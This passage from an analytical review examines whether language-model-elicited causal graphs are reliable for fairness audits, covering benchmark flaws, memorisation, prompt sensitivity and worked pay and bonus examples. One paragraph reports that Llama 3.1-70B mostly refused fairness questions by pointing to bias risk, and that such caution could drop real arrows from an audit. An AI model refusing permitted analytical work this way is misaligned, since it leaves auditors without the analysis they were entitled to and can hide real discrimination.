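| Pairwise questions | 3 | 222 | 0.519 | 6.136 | 6.655 | 40.0 |
| GES | 0 | 45 | about 0 | 2.892 | 6.293 | 14.0 |
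| PC | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.221 | 0.221 | 1.3 |
| NOTEARS | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DAGMA | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Zanna and Sano argue that their method's total is low because it keeps only high-confidence arrows, which may understate bias but makes a false finding of bias less likely. A false path from race to a decision could lead an organisation to correct a problem that doesn't exist.

The same figures also support a much less favourable reading. The active-scoring graph has about three indirect paths, compared with 25 in the reference graph, and its total effect is 16% of the reference total. The direct share of the total effect is also much larger, at 68% compared with 13% in the reference. An auditor using the active-scoring graph would conclude that the main problem was the direct use of sex and race, when most of the effect in the reference passes through schooling, occupation and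 other mediators.

### How an effect can exceed 1

Neither reading should be based on these totals, because they are not effects in the ordinary sense. The benchmark codes income as 1 for high and 0 for low, so changing one attribute can shift average income by at most 1. The shifts for three attributes can add up to at most 3, but the reference total is 4.894.

Zanna and Sano give few details of the calculation. They mention structural equations or "interventional estimators", and define the total effect as the direct effect plus the indirect effect. The figures suggest that this sum counts much of the same gap twice. Under the paper's rule for income, only white men can have a high income. The income variance implied by the reference row means that about 22% of people have one, which is 33% of men and no women, and 29% of white people and nobody else. These two gaps add up to 0.62, almost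 exactly the reference direct effect of 0.623. The direct effect may therefore already contain the whole gap for both attributes before the indirect paths are added.

Adding up the effects along different paths can be valid. Nagesh and colleagues regress each variable on all its direct causes, multiply the coefficients along each path and add the products. In a linear model with the right graph, this divides the gap among the paths. The sum is wrong if effects shared by several paths are counted in full for each one. Suppose women are 30 percentage points less likely than men to have a high income, and also differ in schooling, occupation and hours. Separate regressions might attribute 25 points to schooling, 25 to occupation and 20 to hours. Adding these to the full gap gives 100 points, or 1 as a proportion, and one more path takes the total above that.

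This kind of calculation tends to give a larger total for a graph with more paths. Pairwise questions produced 222 indirect paths and a total of 6.655, higher than the reference. The direct effect is 0.519 in all three prompted graphs, so the false arrow from age did not measurably change it. The inflation in the other two methods' results must have come from the indirect paths, although Zanna and Sano attribute it to this arrow. The row for GES does not add up, since its direct and indirect effects come to less than half its total.

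The last column has a further problem. Zanna and Sano define C_bias as

C_bias = total effect / variance of the outcome

and present it as a way to compare datasets. For a yes-or-no outcome, the variance depends on how common "yes" is. An effect of 0.1 gives a C_bias of 0.4 if half of people have the outcome, and 2.1 if only 5% do. Units matter too. Recording a high income as 100 instead of 1 would multiply the effect by 100 and the variance by 10,000, so C_bias would fall to a hundredth of its value. Nor is it the share of variance due to the sensitive attributes, which could not exceed 1. Zanna and Sano themselves warn that false paths can make a poor method look good on this measure.

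### Some of the arrows leave no trace in the data

The F1 scores depend on whether the records contain evidence for the 28 arrows, and for many of the arrows into income they do not. The extended version lists twelve direct causes of income, but the printed rule uses only five of them (sex, race, capital gain, years of education and weekly hours) plus the hidden cause. The reference graph also includes arrows into income from the other seven (education, occupation, work class, capital loss, relationship, marital status and a survey weight), but these arrows have no effect.

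A quarter of the arrows have no effect, and 15 of the 25 indirect paths end in one of them. One such path is sex → education → income, which Zanna and Sano give as an example of a path their method recovers. In the benchmark, the direct arrow from education to income has no effect, and education affects income only through years of education and through occupation, which determines capital gain.

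This puts data-driven algorithms at a disadvantage. They lose points for omitting arrows that the data could not reveal, while a language model can gain points for including "marital status causes income" because it sounds plausible. The disadvantage is limited, though, because an algorithm that found only the 21 working arrows would still have an F1 of 0.857. GES scored 0.473 mainly because it drew many false arrows.

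The two direct arrows, on which the supporters' case depends most, are nearly as hard to see. Here is the chain of printed rules that leads to a high income:

1. Only white men born in the United States reach the top level of education that the rules produce.
2. Only men at that level enter the occupation with large capital gains.
3. A high income requires a large capital gain, long hours and enough years of education.
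4. The person must also be male and white.

Nearly everyone who meets the third condition is already a white man. A woman could have a large enough capital gain only if the hidden cause were more than three standard deviations above average, which happens about once in 740 cases. Removing the fourth condition would therefore change fewer than one income in a thousand. The equations do include the direct arrows, but there are almost no women or non-white men with large capital gains whose incomes would reveal them. The data-driven algorithms could therefore have missed these arrows even with perfect records.

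In one sense, the names supplied knowledge that the sample could not, as supporters of language models claim. But the benchmark has no control to show that the knowledge was about this dataset. A second version without the fourth condition would have almost identical records and lead to almost the same questions. The language model never sees the records, so it would presumably give the same answers, and the method would again draw both direct arrows, which would now falsely indicate direct discrimination. A convincing test would include both versions and check whether the method could distinguish them.

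The rules also show why missing indirect paths could matter to an auditor. Suppose the employer stopped using sex directly by dropping the requirement to be male. Women would still not enter the occupation with large capital gains, so almost none would gain a high income. Giving women the same schooling and occupations as men would not help either while the direct barrier remained, so both barriers have to be removed. An audit that found only the direct arrow would recommend a change with almost no effect. How serious the omissions are depends on whether the three or so indirect paths that active scoring found include the one through occupation and capital gain, and we can't tell that from the path counts.

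### Tuning with the answers in hand

The comparison also favours active scoring because Zanna and Sano tuned its settings against the reference graph, running 200 trials per dataset. They tried only five values of one setting for NOTEARS and DAGMA, and they report no such search for PC, GES or the other prompting methods.

The most important setting was the maximum number of rounds, which helps determine how many arrows end up in the graph. Tuning it against the reference graph means using the correct answers to decide when to stop, which helps achieve high precision. Testing on four datasets does not guard against this, because all four come from the same graph. A fairer test would choose the settings on one graph and report the score on another.

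The published version confirms part of this. It states that the results come from the best-performing configuration for each run, but leaves the search ranges and data-generating rules to the appendix. The 200 trials and the twelve direct causes of income appear only in the extended version, so someone who read only the conference paper could not tell how far the benchmark favours prompting.

*LLM Cannot Discover Causality* (2025) argues that prompts containing knowledge of the true graph can inflate measured performance, and that this helps explain why so many results in the wider literature are favourable. In Zanna and Sano's case, the true graph influenced the settings rather than the prompts, but the concern is similar.

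The arrow from age may also be missing more because of the scoring than because of the language model, since both other prompting methods drew it. Age has almost no association with income in the benchmark, so a question about the two would get a low statistical score and might never reach the model. If so, the records prevented a mistake the model might have made by relying on the variable names. That would support combining the records with the names, but not trusting names alone.

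Results on the Child graph raise another question about the comparison. Breadth-first search had an F1 of 0.26 when Zanna and Sano ran it, compared with the 0.46 to 0.63 that Jiralerspong and colleagues reported. Zanna and Sano suggest that updates to GPT-4 or differences in implementation may explain the gap. Their own method scored 0.533 after 1,000 trials, which is above their rerun but below the best result Jiralerspong and colleagues reported. Zanna and Sano's 2025 version presents 0.533 as the best result and adds that runs differed little, but the published version describes it as an average.

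### The same approach on real Adult data

In the 2025 version, Zanna and Sano also applied active scoring to the real Adult data, which have no reference graph to tune against. The resulting graph had one direct arrow from a sensitive attribute to income and no indirect paths. Its total effect was 0.0077, compared with 0.386 for PC, 0.214 for GES, 0.389 for pairwise questions and 0.0001 for breadth-first search. They describe their result as simple but acknowledge that it misses race.

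Active scoring also appears to miss sex. PC drew a single direct arrow with an effect of 0.1989, close to the 19-point income gap between men and women in these data, so that arrow presumably came from sex. GES drew two, with a combined effect of 0.2066. The difference, 0.0077, is exactly the effect of the one arrow that active scoring drew. Since that arrow came from neither sex nor race, it must have come from age, where a small effect makes sense because it measures one additional year.

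If this is right, active scoring did the opposite of what it did in the benchmark, where it drew the arrows from sex and race and left out the one from age. The difference could come from the earlier version of the method, the settings or the data. An auditor who relied on this graph would have reported almost no bias in a dataset where men are far more likely than women to have a high income.

### Current models sort variables much better

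GPT-4 is now an old model, so these results may understate what language models can do. In October 2026 Okanović and colleagues published a test of how well newer language models sort variable names into the roles of the standard fairness model.

The test covered twelve cases, including hiring, promotion, lending, insurance and university admissions. Each model saw every case five times, with the variables in different orders, which gave 60 answers per model. Okanović and colleagues scored the answers on whether variables were in the right role, how many pairs were in the right causal order, and whether the whole graph matched the reference. All scores are percentages.

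| Model | Roles (F1) | Causal order | Exact graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.1 | 95.8 | 85.0 |
| Gemma 4-31B | 94.5 | 87.5 | 60.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 95.3 | 83.3 | 58.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 78.1 | 56.4 | 23.3 |
| Llama 3-8B | 73.2 | 45.8 | 11.7 |

GPT-6 Astra matched the reference in 51 of 60 answers. It may have outperformed the other models partly because it ran with high reasoning effort while they had their thinking mode off.

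The reference graphs are what Okanović and colleagues call "reviewed causal assumptions", not established facts about hiring or lending. Two are diagrams from elsewhere in the paper. The other ten are hypothetical examples that the researchers drafted with a language model's help, then revised and reviewed. They do not claim that variable names can identify a single true graph. A high score therefore means that a model agrees with careful researchers about a plausible graph. Because a language model helped with the drafts, some of that agreement could come from assumptions that language models share.

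All nine of GPT-6 Astra's mismatches came from two cases. In one, which used US census data on sex and salary, the reference puts weekly hours before type of employer, on the view that the hours people can work affect which employer they join. GPT-6 Astra reversed this order in all five answers, as if the employer sets the hours. Both orders are reasonable. The choice between them would not alter the overall direct and indirect effects of sex on salary, which do not depend on the arrows among mediators, but it could alter a path-specific effect, such as the one through hours alone.

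The other case, about how an author's primary language affects whether a platform removes a post, matters more for a fairness verdict. The reference treats message content as a mediator, since language can shape what people express. In three of five answers, GPT-6 Astra made it a background variable, which makes sense if "content" means a topic the author chose beforehand. With that change, the part of the gap that involves content counts as mere association instead of an indirect effect of language. The name "message content" fits either meaning, so an auditor would have to find out how the platform defines the variable.

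These scores are good evidence that current models can put familiar variables in a sensible order, but weaker evidence that they can find discrimination, because the template always includes an arrow from the sensitive attribute to the outcome. The roles were also fairly easy to assign. In all twelve cases, putting age, sex, race and region in the background and everything else after the sensitive attribute would have given every variable the right role. None of the cases included a variable like family relationship or native country, whose placement changed the results so much in the Adult data.

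## The case against: an elicited graph is not evidence about the organisation audited

GPT-6 Astra could not infer from the name "message content" what one platform meant by it. Sceptics think other names pose the same problem. Column names can elicit what a language model has learned about work, schooling and pay in general, but an audit needs evidence about the employer being audited.

### Same columns, different employers

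Suppose three firms, Ash, Birch and Cedar, each record sex, grade and hourly pay, and at each firm men average $30 an hour and women $24. The column names are identical, so apart from random variation a language model will return the same graph for all three, with the edges sex → grade, grade → pay and sex → pay.

At Ash, everyone in a senior grade earns 40 dollars and everyone in a junior grade earns 20, but half the men and only a fifth of the women are senior. At Birch, half the men and half the women are senior, but women earn 6 dollars less than men in the same grade. The sceptics are right that if the graph is the same for both firms, it cannot show that Birch underpays women for the same work and Ash does not.

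The best reply is that nobody needs the graph to show it. The graph determines which comparisons to make, and each firm's own records supply the results. With this graph, the formulas for the natural effects give:

| Firm | Direct effect of being a woman | Indirect effect through grade |
|---|---|---|
| Ash | 0 | −6 dollars |
| Birch | −6 dollars | 0 |

The arrow from sex to pay only allows for an influence, so an estimate of zero at Ash is no contradiction.

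The reply fails for Cedar. Its records are identical to Ash's, but its managers first negotiate pay with each person, and the payroll office then labels everyone on 40 dollars as senior. So grade is an effect of pay, and the whole gap comes from how managers set women's pay. The formulas still give a direct effect of zero, because women and men with the same label earn the same. Neither the names nor the records reveal the mistake, so somebody has to ask how Cedar assigns grades.

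The division of labour therefore works if the graph includes every route that might exist, each variable has the role it plays in that organisation, no unrecorded common cause distorts the comparisons, and the records include men and women in comparable positions. An unnecessary arrow does little harm, since the data can show that its effect is zero. A missing arrow does more harm, but the data sometimes reveal it. For example, a graph without the arrow sex → pay would imply that men and women in the same grade earn the same, which Birch's records contradict.

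The records must also come from the organisation itself. Okanović and colleagues combine a model's graph with the American Community Survey, which suits their example of writing synthetic applicant profiles, but the resulting effects describe the United States rather than any one employer.

### When the model also interprets the records

An auditor might also ask the model to read the data, but the model can still judge by the variables' names instead. Du, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning*, gave three models data on a drink and people's health, changing only the drink's name and whether the data showed benefit or harm. Each model was right in two of the four cases. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash concluded that "HealthPlus" was beneficial and "UltraSugar" harmful, whatever the data showed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet called the drink beneficial in all four cases, regardless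 of the name or the data.

In a second example, which concerns fairness directly, Du and colleagues asked models whether Dutch research funding data showed bias in favour of men. Every model they tested answered wrongly, either attributing the difference in raw success rates to gender or invoking Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in pooled data disappears or reverses within subgroups. A proper analysis found no statistical evidence of bias within any discipline, and women had not applied disproportionately to the more competitive disciplines. Van der Lee and Ellemers published these data in 2015 under a title stating that gender contributes to funding success, so the models may have been repeating a published conclusion.

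CausalPitfalls is a benchmark of 75 questions and 75 datasets that tests ten models on common errors in causal analysis. The best model, o4-mini, earned 40.7% of the available points when it read the data directly and 43.0% when it wrote code to analyse them. GPT-4.1's score rose from 25.2% to 37.3% with code, while Mistral-7B's fell from 14.4% to 7.7%. On the hardest questions, which gave no hint about what to adjust for, o4-mini scored 17.8% without code and 32.8% with it.

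Those models are now old. On *CausalDS* (2026), a benchmark for data-analysis agents, GPT-6 had a pass rate of 96.1% and GPT-5.5 had a pass rate of 81.0%. The tasks differ, so these scores can't be compared directly with the older models' scores, but current models may well handle data better than GPT-4o did. Better analysis still would not distinguish Ash from Cedar, because the file doesn't contain the information needed to tell them apart.

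### Reciting published graphs

The case for elicited graphs depends partly on benchmark scores, and a model can score well on a published graph because it saw that graph in training. Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues (2025), in *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks*, tested this with GPT-4 on graphs from bnlearn, a public repository that includes the Asia and Child networks.

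In one test, GPT-4 was given only the name of a dataset and asked for its variables. It listed every variable in Child, Cancer and Alarm, and scored 0.75 on Asia. Reasoning cannot explain this, because a name such as "Alarm" does not determine which variables the graph's creators chose.

In another test they gave GPT-4 all the variable names and asked for the arrows. It had a perfect F1 score on Asia, Cancer and Earthquake, but scored only 0.44 on Child and 0.49 on Alarm. This evidence is weaker, since a model might infer some arrows from the names. The results also suggest that GPT-4 had memorised Child's variables much better than its arrows. The score of 0.44 is close to the 0.46 that Jiralerspong and colleagues obtained on Child with breadth-first search and no data, so it is unclear what the search added.

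Srivastava and colleagues then collected four graphs that experts had published after GPT-4's training data ended in 2021. The table gives F1 scores. The methods that use records ran on simulated nonlinear data. "Hybrid" combines the breadth-first graph with the PC algorithm.

| Graph | Variables | Arrows | Breadth-first, GPT-4 | Best data-only method | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, respiratory | 11 | 20 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.71 |
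| Alzheimer's disease | 11 | 19 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Swedish bus delays | 11 | 10 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| COVID-19, complications | 63 | 138 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.07 |

These are all well below the 0.93 that breadth-first search scored on Asia. Memorisation probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because Asia is also a smaller graph of textbook medicine. Names may still be useful, since GPT-4 did far better than the data-only methods on the respiratory graph, though it did far worse on bus delays, where general knowledge presumably helps less.

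The memory tests on the new graphs are less convincing than they look. GPT-4 scored exactly zero when it was given all the variable names and had to supply the arrows, but it scored 0.56 and 0.60 on two of these graphs in a breadth-first search. Refusals or badly formatted answers may explain some of the zeros.

Srivastava and colleagues offer the hybrid as a constructive reply, and it did best on all four graphs. It did so by keeping every link the model proposed, even when PC's tests find the two variables independent. On the respiratory graph, this raised recall from 0.45 to 0.80 and cut precision from 0.90 to 0.64. In an audit, the records could therefore add links to the model's graph but never remove one. Srivastava and colleagues also tried deleting arrows afterwards with significance tests, which lowered the scores. As they describe the procedure, however, it deletes the arrows with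 the smallest p-values first, which are the ones the data support most strongly. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether sensible pruning would help.

Other tests suggest that memorisation explains only some of the good results. *DMCD* (2026) reports that the language model in its system could neither complete distinctive sentences from the benchmark papers nor identify which papers had used the datasets. This is somewhat reassuring, but a model can learn a graph without learning where it came from. In *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026), Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues screened 72 combinations of model and graph and flagged five as suspicious, all involving a version of the Asia graph.

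Better benchmarks would help, but researchers have been slow to adopt them. *The Landscape of Causal Discovery Data* (Brouillard, Squires and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 167 papers on causal discovery from major machine-learning conferences. Of the papers that used real data, 35% used only Sachs, a set of protein measurements from immune cells whose reference graph is disputed. Social science supplied about 6% of the real or realistic datasets and economics 5%.

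Brouillard and colleagues recommend scoring a method on whether it predicts the results of an intervention it has not seen. Reciting a published graph helps on this test only if the graph is right. Biology has larger datasets for such tests, including one with 1,158 gene interventions. But researchers using real data that included interventions skipped this kind of test 89% of the time.

An auditor can reasonably answer that a relationship the model has memorised, such as schooling affecting pay, is still true. Srivastava and colleagues make a similar point about science, where a model that only reproduces known relationships still saves a researcher time. But memorisation inflates the model's test scores, so they overstate how well it will do on an employer's own variables. None of these memory tests covers the Adult data, for which fairness researchers have published causal graphs.

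### Stereotypes drawn as arrows

Many stereotypes are causal claims about groups, so a model could include one as an arrow in a causal graph. Zanna and Sano list this among the limitations of their method. Few experiments test for this directly, and the closest is *BiasCause* (Xie, Yin and colleagues, 2025), which put 1,788 questions about eight sensitive attributes to four models and had each model output the causal graph behind its answer.

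The 800 fairness questions ask which group is more likely, for example, to be the main carer for elderly parents. The 400 factual questions ask, for instance, who mainly worked in the textile mills of the early Industrial Revolution. The other 588 give a person's name and ask for a suitable job, a field of study or a personality trait. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Fairness questions | Factual questions | Name questions |
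|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 13.8 | 92.7 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 2-27B | 10.2 | 92.1 | 14.7 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 4.6 | 93.2 | 0.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.1 | 94.0 | 0.0 |

The high failure rate in the first column does not measure false arrows, because Xie and colleagues label a graph biased if it contains any path from a sensitive attribute to an outcome on which groups ought to be equal, whether or not the path exists in the world. A fairness audit searches for such paths. If women do most of the caring for elderly parents and work shorter hours as a result, an auditor needs the graph to include that arrow. Xie and colleagues also had a model write questions that other models were likely to answer with bias, so the failure rate does not measure how models perform in ordinary use.

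The name questions are better evidence. In 46% to 63% of the wrong answers, the model inferred gender or race from the name and then used that inference to explain the job or trait. A name does not cause a person's gender, and being called "Edward" is not a reason to recommend a particular career to someone.

Asking for a graph may also have reduced accuracy on the fairness questions. Without that request, accuracy was higher for Gemini 1.5 Pro (27.1%) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (30.0%), though it hardly changed for the other two models.

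Training a model to avoid stereotypes could cause the opposite error, a missing arrow. When Llama 3.1-70B answered a fairness question correctly, it usually refused and pointed to the risk of bias. Gemma 2-27B mostly avoided mentioning a sensitive group. In an audit, the same caution could lead a model to leave out a real arrow from race to a loan decision. That would probably be worse than adding a stereotyped arrow, because auditors can test an arrow against the records only if it is in the graph.

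This is also the best reply to the worry about stereotypes. A false arrow from sex to pay is a hypothesis, and good records from the employer can show that its effect is near zero. The reply doesn't cover cases where a stereotype affects how a model sorts variables into roles, or where the records contain the same bias as the text. A more useful experiment would give current models variables for which a stereotype suggests one graph and strong evidence supports another, then count how often they draw each.

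### Different prompts, different graphs

An audit's result should not depend on who ran it. Zanna and Sano failed to reproduce the published breadth-first scores on both Child and the 221-variable pain graph, where their runs drew about 43 arrows and none was correct. They suspect that differences in token limits and message handling were responsible, and they lacked the original variable descriptions for the pain graph. An auditor repeating a colleague's work a year later could face the same problems, and the model might also have changed.

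Kumar and colleagues measured sensitivity to prompts using 12 open-weight models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Phi families, five prompts, six graphs and about 2.5 million queries. No prompt was consistently best. Worked examples and step-by-step reasoning often led models to draw more arrows without a comparable gain in precision. Recall exceeded precision in 68 of the 72 combinations of model and graph, so models usually drew too many arrows.

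The kind of error matters more to an auditor than the number of errors. Asked in every prompt whether A *directly* causes B, the models still drew a direct arrow for 40.0% of the pairs that the reference graph connects only indirectly and for 36.0% of the pairs whose arrow runs the other way. The rate for the remaining unconnected pairs was 28.2%. In a pay audit, mistaking an indirect link for a direct one makes an effect that runs through schooling look like direct discrimination. High stated confidence did not rule out these errors, since the models reported at least 80% confidence in more than four-fifths of the false arrows for indirect and reversed pairs.

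The choice of model and the wording of the variable descriptions matter too. In *Stress-Testing the Robustness of LLM-Based Causal Inference*, Patel, Patel and colleagues (2026) used an F1 score that partly penalises uncertain answers. GPT-4.1-mini's score rose from 0.293 with variable names alone to 0.842 with the richest descriptions, and GPT-4.1's rose from 0.706 to 0.824. GPT-5.2 scored close to 1.00. But they tested only the Asia network, and their richest descriptions include causal hints that give away part of the graph, so an auditor who wrote similar descriptions would be supplying part of the graph to the model.

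Newer models do not always perform better. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) tested models on formal questions generated from causal graphs. GPT-4-0613 answered 71.0% correctly, GPT-5.2 76.3% and the later GPT-5.6-luna 66.7%. Even GPT-6 Astra gave "message content" different roles when Okanović and colleagues changed the order of the variables.

One remedy is to repeat the questions and keep only the answers that recur. Li and Russo ran GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash five times and required all five runs to agree. This removes random variation but not sensitivity to wording. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), a study of gene selection, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude each gave the same answer whenever an identical prompt was repeated, but small changes in wording often changed the selection substantially. Repeats should therefore vary the prompt and the model. Kumar and colleagues found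 that agreement across prompts or across models was a better guide to correctness than stated confidence, although the difference was not statistically significant.

Sceptics should concede that if an auditor publishes the graph, anyone can repeat the calculations, even if no model ever draws the same graph again. But a company could still run a prompt twenty times and submit the graph that shows the least discrimination. Fixing the model version, the prompts and the rule for combining answers before anyone estimates an effect would prevent most of this selection.

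### Should a model decide at all?

*LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* makes the most far-reaching objection, that a language model should never determine whether an arrow exists or which way it points, either directly or by supplying prior knowledge to an algorithm.

Its theoretical argument is weak. It starts from the fact that language models predict each word from all the words before it, while in a causal graph each variable depends only on its direct causes. In "because it rained, the ground is wet, causing people to walk carefully", a model predicts the last words from both the rain and the wet ground, although only the wet ground directly affects how people walk. But the order in which a system produces words does not limit what the words can express, and people also speak one word at a time.

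The argument about prior knowledge is stronger. Several methods add a term for the model's opinion to a statistical score:

σ(G; data, prior) = σ(G; data) + σ(G; prior)

The paper objects that the data term and the prior term are on different scales, since the data term grows with the number of records and the prior term does not, so either can outweigh the other. This objection holds when the prior term is an arbitrary number rather than a probability. Otherwise, adding a log-prior to a log-likelihood is ordinary Bayesian practice, and the prior should matter less as data accumulate. In an experiment with GPT-4 on 14 small bnlearn datasets, the paper reports that this scoring left most of GPT-4's errors in place when the prompts used general background text. Careful prompts reduced the errors, but only because a person had refined them.

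The paper would still let a model guide the search for a graph, provided that a statistical score makes the final choice. In practice, it is hard to keep the model's guidance from affecting that choice. Before the search begins, the proposed system lets the model exclude pairs that it considers very unlikely to be causally related. If it excluded the pair of sex and pay, the search might be unable to find direct discrimination in the records. The model may also suggest which arrow to drop from a cycle. Where the score cannot distinguish between an arrow's two directions, the model's starting graph may determine which one is chosen.

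### Human experts also disagree

An auditor who rejects the model is left with human experts, who are also an imperfect standard. The Alzheimer's graph that Srivastava and colleagues used came from five experts whose graphs differed substantially. It keeps every arrow that at least two of them drew, so it can include an arrow that the other three left out. The COVID-19 graphs took repeated sessions with 7 to 12 experts, followed by workshops and independent checks. For the bus data, experts listed only some arrows that must exist and some that cannot.

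A score of 0.56 against the Alzheimer's consensus is therefore hard to judge. Srivastava and colleagues do not report how well each expert would have scored against the graph the group agreed on. The model would be an inexpensive substitute for an expert if a typical expert also scored about 0.6, but not if a typical expert scored 0.9.

An auditor also learns more from disagreement among experts than from disagreement among runs of one model, because experts can draw on different training and experience, while the runs draw on the same training data and can all repeat the same mistake. Using models from several companies helps, but they have probably learned from much of the same text. An expert can also visit Cedar and ask the payroll office whether grade or pay comes first, which is impossible for a model prompted only with column names.

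## How wrong arrows change the fairness verdict

At Cedar, one reversed arrow was enough to hide unequal pay. Other mistakes in a causal graph barely matter, so whether an auditor can rely on an elicited graph depends more on which arrows are wrong than on how many.

### Same records, opposite verdicts

Suppose a firm employs 500 married and 500 unmarried people, and an auditor wants to know whether it favours married people when it awards bonuses. Some countries' discrimination laws cover marital status. The firm's records also give each person's grade.

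| | Seniors | Seniors with a bonus | Juniors | Juniors with a bonus | All with a bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Married | 400 | 240 | 100 | 30 | 270 (54%) |
| Unmarried | 200 | 120 | 300 | 90 | 210 (42%) |

Let A stand for being married, C for being senior and Y for getting a bonus. The chance of being senior is 0.8 for married people and 0.4 for unmarried people. The chance of a bonus is 0.6 for seniors and 0.3 for juniors, whatever their marital status.

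If marriage helps people get promoted, the graph is A → C → Y and grade is a mediator:

Total effect = (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3) − (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.3) = 0.54 − 0.42 = 0.12

Natural direct effect = (0.6 − 0.6) × 0.4 + (0.3 − 0.3) × 0.6 = 0

Natural indirect effect = 0.6 × (0.8 − 0.4) + 0.3 × (0.2 − 0.6) = 0.12

But perhaps promotion makes people more likely to marry, because they can afford to. The graph is then A ← C → Y, and grade is a confounder. The auditor has to compare married and unmarried people within each grade and weight the grades by their size:

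Total effect = (0.6 − 0.6) × 0.6 + (0.3 − 0.3) × 0.4 = 0

Under the first graph, the firm favours married people for promotion, and marriage causes the whole 12-point gap. Under the second, marriage has no effect on bonuses. The two graphs belong to the same equivalence class, so more records of this kind could not distinguish them, though wedding and promotion dates probably could.

Binkytė and colleagues derive general formulas for these two graphs. For both, their formula for the direct effect averages over the grades of the whole workforce. That is correct if grade is a confounder, but if it is a mediator, the average should be over the grades of unmarried people. The difference matters when the effect of marriage on bonuses depends on grade. If married seniors had a 70% chance of a bonus instead of 60%, the direct effect would be 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 with grade as a mediator and 0.1 × 0.6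 = 0.06 with grade as a confounder. Reversing the arrow between the attribute and a mediator can therefore change the direct effect as well as the other two.

### What each kind of error does

To compare the errors, suppose that marriage also directly raises the chance of a bonus by 10 percentage points in both grades. Married seniors then have a 70% chance and married juniors a 40% chance. The correct graph has three arrows, A → C, C → Y and A → Y. The total effect is 0.22, of which 0.10 is direct and 0.12 is indirect.

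The table shows the results for an auditor who has a wrong graph and unlimited records. The auditor estimates each variable's equation from its direct causes in that graph, then combines the effects along the paths. The last column shows whether the graph implies an independence that does not hold in the records.

| Error in the graph | Total | Direct | Indirect | Records contradict it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
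| None | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.12 | No |
| A → Y missing | 0.137 | 0 | 0.137 | Yes |
| A → C missing | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | Yes |
| Both arrows out of A missing | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| C → Y missing | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0 | Yes |
| A → C reversed | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | No |
| C → Y reversed | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0 | No |

Leaving out the direct arrow removes direct discrimination from the verdict and slightly inflates the indirect effect. Seniors get bonuses 66.7% of the time and juniors 32.5%, a difference of 34.2 points. A senior grade adds only 30 of those points, and the other 4.2 come from marriage, since more of the seniors are married. Multiplying 0.342 by the 0.4 difference in promotion gives the inflated indirect effect of 0.137.

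If the graph omits the arrow from the attribute to the mediator, the audit misses the indirect effect. If it omits both arrows out of the attribute, every estimated effect is exactly zero, whatever the records contain. Resampling the records then gives zero every time, so the confidence interval has no width and the verdict looks certain, even though the data did not inform it.

If the graph omits the arrow from the mediator to the outcome, the total effect is still correct, but all of it counts as direct. An auditor would then accuse the firm of using marital status in its bonus decisions, when more than half of the gap comes from promotions. In the earlier version of the example, which had no direct arrow, the same omission would reduce the total effect to zero.

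As at Birch, a missing arrow leaves evidence in the data. A graph without A → C implies that married and unmarried people are equally likely to be senior, but in the records 80% of married people are senior, compared with 40% of unmarried people. Reversing an arrow in this graph leaves no such evidence, because every pair of variables is still linked, so the graph implies no independence that a test could reject. Correcting a reversed arrow requires knowing which variable came first. Variable names ought to help most with this, but the models that Kumar and colleagues tested often drew arrows backwards.

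If the rest of the graph is right, an invented direct arrow is the mildest error because its estimated effect is zero, as at Ash. With few records, though, the estimate will differ from zero by chance and may look significant.

The invented arrow can mislead an audit when the graph also contains other errors. In the original records, where marriage has no direct effect, a graph that also lacks C → Y counts the whole 0.12 indirect effect as direct. An unrecorded common cause of promotion and bonuses, such as ability, can also make a direct effect appear where none exists. If the firm promotes married people more readily, unmarried people need more ability to reach a senior grade. Unmarried senior staff then earn more bonuses than married senior staff, so the firm appears to penalise marriage.

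An auditor can catch some of these mistakes by comparing the total effect, added up over the graph's paths, with the raw gap between the groups. The two should be equal if the attribute has no causes in the graph. Here the raw gap is 0.22, but the paths add up to only 0.10 when A → C is missing, which shows that the graph is wrong. This check cannot catch a reversed arrow between A and C, because the attribute then has a cause in the graph and the two numbers should differ anyway.

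### A missing arrow can make an audit look more certain

Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2026) show this false certainty in a simulation in *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*. They audit a predictor by running a discovery algorithm on 100 resampled versions of the data to get a collection of plausible graphs. For each person and each graph, they compute what the predictor's score would have been if the person's sensitive attribute were different. If the scores vary a lot between graphs, the audit is unreliable.

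The simulated data had a binary attribute and two other variables, X₁ and X₂, that the predictor used. When Valério and colleagues supplied a full causal ordering of the variables, the average variance of a random forest's scores was 0.0166. When they instead forbade the arrow from the attribute to X₁, which exists in the true graph, the variance fell to 0.0017. For a gradient-boosted model, it fell from 0.0063 to 0.0004. The share of decisions that switched with the attribute also fell. X₁ no longer changed when the attribute did, so all the graphs gave it the same wrong value.

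Forbidding the arrow to X₂ did not have this effect. The random forest's variance was 0.0248, close to the 0.0277 it had when the algorithm received no background knowledge. So wrong constraints may or may not show up as instability in an audit.

### How far verdicts moved on real data

Binkytė and colleagues measured how much the choice of graph matters on COMPAS, a dataset of defendants in Broward County, Florida, compiled by the news organisation ProPublica. They used race, sex, age, number of prior offences and whether the person committed a violent crime within two years. They compared graphs from four algorithms, PC, FCI, GES and SBCN, the last of which other researchers designed for studying discrimination. They counted effects through age or sex as indirect discrimination and effects through prior offences as explained.

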